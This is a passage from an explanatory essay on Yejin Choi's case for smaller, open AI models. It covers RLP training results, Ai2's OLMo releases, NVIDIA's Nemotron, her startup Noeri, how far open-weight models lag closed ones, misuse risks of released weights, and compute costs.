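| Ordinary, 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
| Ordinary, 6 billion tokens, same compute as RLP | 38.04 |
| RLP, 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

Of the three methods, RLP provides the best evidence for Choi's view, because the comparison holds the model and the compute fixed and changes only the method. The advantage shrinks after post-training. In a separate comparison, after identical post-training, the RLP model scored 42.51 and the ordinary one 39.90. Those two models were trained on the same amount of text, so the RLP model also used more compute.

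The same thing happened with a larger, 12-billion-parameter model. RLP raised its average from 42.81 to 61.32, but after post-training the lead fell from more than 18 points to less than three. On science tests where the researchers averaged four answers to each question, the ordinary model did slightly better.

RLP was also applied late, after the 12-billion-parameter model had already been trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. By the rule for training compute given earlier, that took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or nearly six years on the eight servers in the earlier example. RLP made the last stage of training more productive, but the earlier training still had to be funded.

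Large companies can use RLP too. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used it to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 60.66 to 65.00. In their test at equal compute, RLP beat an earlier method that Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) called a "new scaling paradigm" in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, but a company with a thousand times more compute can also use them and stay ahead.

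### What more compute bought in 2026

The strongest evidence against Choi's doubts about scale comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, programs that work on a task with little supervision, found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of work for a single agent.

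Choi had said in 2023 that nobody knew how far scaling would go, so the result does not contradict her directly. But it makes a low limit much less plausible. OpenAI also ran many agents at once, a kind of scaling that the number of parameters does not measure. A small model might allow a university to run more agents on the same chips, but no university could match 10,000 agents running a leading company's model. It is unclear how much of the approach came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

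*AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, states that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress", but it also counts better algorithms and data as important. Choi's three methods are examples of both, so the disagreement is partly about where the next improvement will come from and how much money each source should get.

Falling prices support her expectation that AI will become cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models small enough to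 run on a consumer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading models.

But these are the costs of using a model, and training the most capable ones is still expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes serving customers, so it is not the price of a training run, but it shows that a leading company's bill can grow greatly even as each answer gets cheaper.

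The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than it appears, because those companies' models are getting cheaper as well as better. Choi would not welcome this conclusion. Both models in the science example came from OpenAI. If OpenAI can sell a good answer for a fraction of a cent, many users will have little reason to run a small model of their own, unless they want to inspect it, change it or keep their data private.

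The same prices weaken Choi's complaint about herding. Large companies have clearly worked hard to make AI cheaper to use, and they have commercial reasons to continue. They have less reason to share how they do it, or to look for a way for models to learn from only as many words as a child hears. Public money could make the most difference in those two areas, although nobody yet knows whether such a way of learning exists.

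## Open models and data, from Ai2 to NVIDIA and Noeri

Companies have little commercial reason to share their methods, but Choi has asked them to share their data. In her 2023 TED talk, she said models are trained on raw text from the web, examples that people write specially for training, and people's judgments of a model's answers. Anyone can read the web text, but much of it is racist, sexist or false. Companies therefore add the written examples, which she compared to textbooks, and the judgments, which she compared to a tutor's feedback. She repeated speculation that these additions had cost tens of millions of dollars. Outsiders did not know what was in them, and Choi said they "should be open and publicly available" so that people could make sure they reflected diverse norms and values.

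Downloadable parameters don't allow this kind of inspection. Suppose a model usually answers that adult children should care for their parents at home. A researcher with the parameters can ask the question a thousand times and count how often the model gives that answer. A researcher who also has the human judgments used to train it can see how many people rated such answers and whether the majority was narrow. They can then change the balance of those judgments and retrain the model. Choi could explain why Delphi leaned left because her laboratory had collected its data and knew who had labelled it.

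Web text is harder to inspect because there is so much of it. One person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 17,000 years to get through 3 trillion tokens, so researchers have to search the text with programs. The specially written examples and the judgments are easier to inspect. Delphi has 1.7 million examples, few enough for a team to read a useful sample.

Some communities don't want their data open to everyone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Like Choi, the broadcaster wants AI to serve people whom large companies neglect, but it pursues this by restricting the data.

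### OLMo and Dolma

Ai2 came closest to what Choi had asked for. It published its Dolma dataset, about 3 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code, books and other text, along with the OLMo models it trained on the data. Lambert (2026), who helped build OLMo, dates the first release to February 2024, OLMo 2 to November 2024 and Olmo 3 to November 2025 in his lecture *Open Language Models*. The largest of the first models had 7 billion parameters, and the later two generations reached 32 billion. In its announcement *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data".

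Choi worked at Ai2 and had called for this kind of release, but OLMo was not her project. Dirk Groeneveld and Luca Soldaini were lead authors on the 2024 OLMo and Dolma papers, neither of which Choi co-wrote. She contributed to open data through work that includes ATOMIC and the collections of moral judgments behind Delphi, which she told the TED audience anyone could inspect and correct. She also co-wrote the paper on infini-gram, a 2024 search tool that counts how often any phrase occurs in trillions of tokens of training text. The paper's lead author, Jiacheng Liu, later joined Noeri's founding team.

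Reproducing the models still takes a lot of computing power, even with everything published. Training the largest OLMo 2 model on about 6 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the rule for training compute. The eight servers in the earlier example would need nearly five years to do that.

In 2026 the programme lost many of the people who had built it. GeekWire reported that Ali Farhadi was stepping down as chief executive and that Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, would take over temporarily. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*, at least ten former Ai2 staff went to Microsoft, including Farhadi and the core of the OLMo team. Lambert left as well. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* he recalled that the team had been too slow to react to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before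 answering, and that Olmo 3 came out months later than the team had hoped. The programme's models and data remain public.

Ai2 has continued to release open software and models without them. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large models that use only some of their parameters for each token. On 30 November it followed with Olmicro, the first of what it called a series of releases covering "the entire stack behind AI". Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They come with training code and checkpoints, copies of each model saved partway through training, so that researchers can study how it learns. A university could train a model of the largest Olmicro size on a trillion tokens in about 24 days with the same eight servers. The researchers Choi wants to help could therefore run full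 experiments again, but only on models far less capable than the leading ones.

### NVIDIA and its Nemotron models

By then Choi had long since left Ai2. In April 2023 she told the TED audience that she worked at a university and a nonprofit institute and could not afford a massive collection of chips. She was a senior director at NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, by 16 January 2025, when Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced her appointment as a professor and senior fellow (Stanford HAI, 2025). She therefore joined NVIDIA between those dates, and she had left by November 2026, when Noeri described her as having "previously led research at Ai2 and NVIDIA".

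NVIDIA also develops open models called Nemotron, including the 12-billion-parameter model in the RLP experiments. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum and uses Nemotron as his main example of partial openness, because NVIDIA releases a good amount of the training data but not all of it. A researcher who finds no trace of a test's answers in the released data therefore can't be sure that the model never saw them. A thorough search of Olmo 3's training data can come much closer to ruling that out.

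NVIDIA also helps fund Ai2's open models. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* describes a combined award of $152 million from NVIDIA and the US National Science Foundation, announced in August 2025, to build fully open models for science. This resembles the shared infrastructure that Choi requested at the United Nations a month later, except that a company is supplying some of the money. NVIDIA also supplies the project's hardware, which uses its Blackwell Ultra chips, according to Ai2's *OMAI compute now live*.

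A chip company has an obvious reason to support free models. Lambert lists several motives for openness, including big companies' wish to "commoditize their complements", which means lowering the price of whatever customers need alongside the company's own product. If good models are free, more organisations can afford to adapt and run them, and those organisations need chips. NVIDIA and Choi both want many more people to build AI, but their interests may diverge over efficiency. A customer who gets the same answer from a model one-tenth the size needs less computing per answer, though the lower cost may lead them to ask for many more. NVIDIA also has no commercial reason to want strong competitors in chips.

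Choi did not soften her criticism of large models while she worked at NVIDIA. In an interview with the Stanford institute published on the day of her appointment, she called them "excessively large, expensive, and limited to the few tech companies" able to build them. She did not discuss NVIDIA's interests in that interview and does not appear to have explained elsewhere how they fit with her criticism. Noeri's site says only that working at NVIDIA gave her a taste for taking risks and turning research into products.

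Outsiders can check a fully open model regardless of who paid for it, so NVIDIA's funding does not discredit the research. Ai2's dependence on NVIDIA is a more serious problem, because Ai2 would need another source of money, and perhaps of chips, if NVIDIA stopped supporting open models.

### Noeri and the case for many AIs

Choi founded Noeri in 2026 with Carlos Guestrin, a Stanford professor who co-created the machine-learning tool XGBoost and formerly led machine learning at Apple. They are co-chief executives. The company launched on 16 November with $110 million. Dina (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the investment, with NVIDIA, Cisco and Snowflake as strategic investors, meaning companies with a business interest in the field. The founding team also includes Jaehun Jung, the lead author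 of *Prismatic Synthesis*.

Noeri sells AI that keeps improving as a company uses it. The software analyzes the customer's data and working methods and proposes changes, such as rewriting the instructions for a task, adding a tool, sending one step to a cheaper model, or training a new model where worthwhile. Each proposal includes an explanation and needs a person's approval. An insurer, for example, might use an expensive model for every part of a claim. Noeri's system could train a small model on the insurer's past corrections to sort routine claims, and keep the expensive one for disputes.

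The idea came partly from work with a Stanford microbiology and immunology team that wanted to spend less on OpenAI's models. In *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*, Wheatley (2026) reports Choi saying that a small model which had learned to use OpenAI's older models did better than GPT-5 on the team's projects. This is her account of one team's work, and GPT-5 was more than a year old when Noeri launched. The small model also relied on OpenAI's models, much as Choi's distillation research relied on GPT-3, so the team spent less but still depended on OpenAI.

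Choi and Guestrin make a commercial argument for many AIs as well as the argument about shared blind spots. They compare a single central AI to a consultant who advises all of a company's competitors, can change the terms at any time and "can never be brought in-house". They write that few companies would depend on such a consultant for their main operations. The comparison is persuasive on dependence, because a company that rents a closed model cannot stop the owner from raising the price or withdrawing the model. But it overstates the lack of choice, since several companies sell leading models and customers can switch between them.

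Noeri promises customers that they will own their data, workflows and models. But its system works with both closed and open-weight models, and a customer cannot own a closed model that belongs to OpenAI. An insurer that sends disputes to that model owns only the instructions for handling them. If it used only open-weight models, it could keep running the whole system even if every supplier stopped dealing with it.

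Customer ownership also differs from public openness. A hospital that owns a model trained on its patients' records has good reason to keep it private, and researchers elsewhere then know no more about it than about GPT-5. On its site, Noeri offers customers AIs that "remain entirely yours" but does not promise to publish models, data or code, and it does not appear to have made that promise elsewhere. Its business could spread control among many more organisations, which is one of Choi's aims, but it does little to meet her 2023 request that the public be able to inspect what shapes a model's values.

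### How far open-weight models are behind

Noeri's customers have a real alternative to closed models only if open-weight ones are good enough. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its parameters became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores came from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

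| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the companies' best private work.

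Three months can still matter. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from tests of how long a task AI can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would take. Closed models had been doubling that length every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a ratio of:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

A closed model could therefore handle tasks about 74 percent longer than an open one. For much shorter tasks, either would do.

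The small gap weakens Choi's claim that only a few companies can control very capable AI. Once Moonshot published Kimi's parameters, any organisation with enough hardware could run a model that would have matched the best closed ones in early September. But open models stay close only if companies keep releasing new ones. Kimi was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because it had not changed. Moonshot or Amazon could stop publishing, and few others could afford to replace them.

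Most of the widely used open-weight models also come from China. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. This spreads control beyond the United States, but still to a small group of companies. Their releases don't provide the open data Choi asks for either. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

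### Misuse of models that nobody can recall

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train away its refusals to help with crime, and the developer cannot switch off the copies. The small gap between open and closed models makes this more worrying. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models' cybersecurity abilities for Epoch AI and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If a closed model becomes good at breaking into computers in January, criminals may be able to download a similar one by August.

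Licences offer little protection. Lambert lists conditions that some developers attach to them, such as bans on certain uses or a separate agreement for hosting companies above $20 million in revenue. A legitimate company will usually comply, but a criminal won't, and courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

Defenders of openness can reply that the six-month delay gives software companies time to find and fix weaknesses with the better closed models before attackers have open models of the same ability. This works only if the companies find the weaknesses and their customers install the fixes. Lambert also argues that openness improves safety because more researchers can study how models work. Researchers can get much of that benefit from older or smaller models, though, while attackers gain most from the newest and most capable ones.

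The objection is therefore much stronger against releasing the most capable models than against most of what Choi has worked on. A model of Olmicro's size adds little to what a criminal can already download, and publishing people's judgments of a chatbot's manners adds even less. Training data on how to attack computers would be more dangerous to release, and Choi made no exception for it in the TED talk.

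Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them from anyone. Hospitals, small countries and Noeri's customers can therefore keep using the model, but so can criminals. This makes it difficult to decide which models should be open, because any way to recall dangerous models would also give someone the power to recall useful ones.

### Chips and cloud services

Running a free model still requires hardware. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each, compared with 32 gigabytes for the small teacher in *Prismatic Synthesis*. Most organisations would have to rent the hardware from a cloud company, and Amazon, which gave Ergo away, is one of the largest. Open release can therefore make customers dependent on the owner of the data centre instead of the owner of the model.

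Mozilla published a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27 percent named high infrastructure or compute costs as an obstacle to using open models, more than named any other problem. Only 17 percent said the models did not perform well enough. But cost does not seem to drive people away, since developers who had given up on open models mentioned it about as often as those who still used them. The two groups differed more in their complaints about running the systems.

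Renting a computer still leaves a customer with more freedom than renting a closed model. Someone who runs Kimi can move the same parameters to another cloud company if the first one raises its prices, and competition between hosts should keep prices down. Smaller models reduce the dependence on cloud companies further. By Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Those gaps are large for difficult work, but many tasks don't need the best model. Farmers in East Africa, for example, photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

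Training models without depending on the owners of large computers is harder, but public money can help. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released its parameters, data and code. The consortium did not have to rent computers from a cloud company or ask one for permission, though its main machine, Alps, runs on NVIDIA chips.
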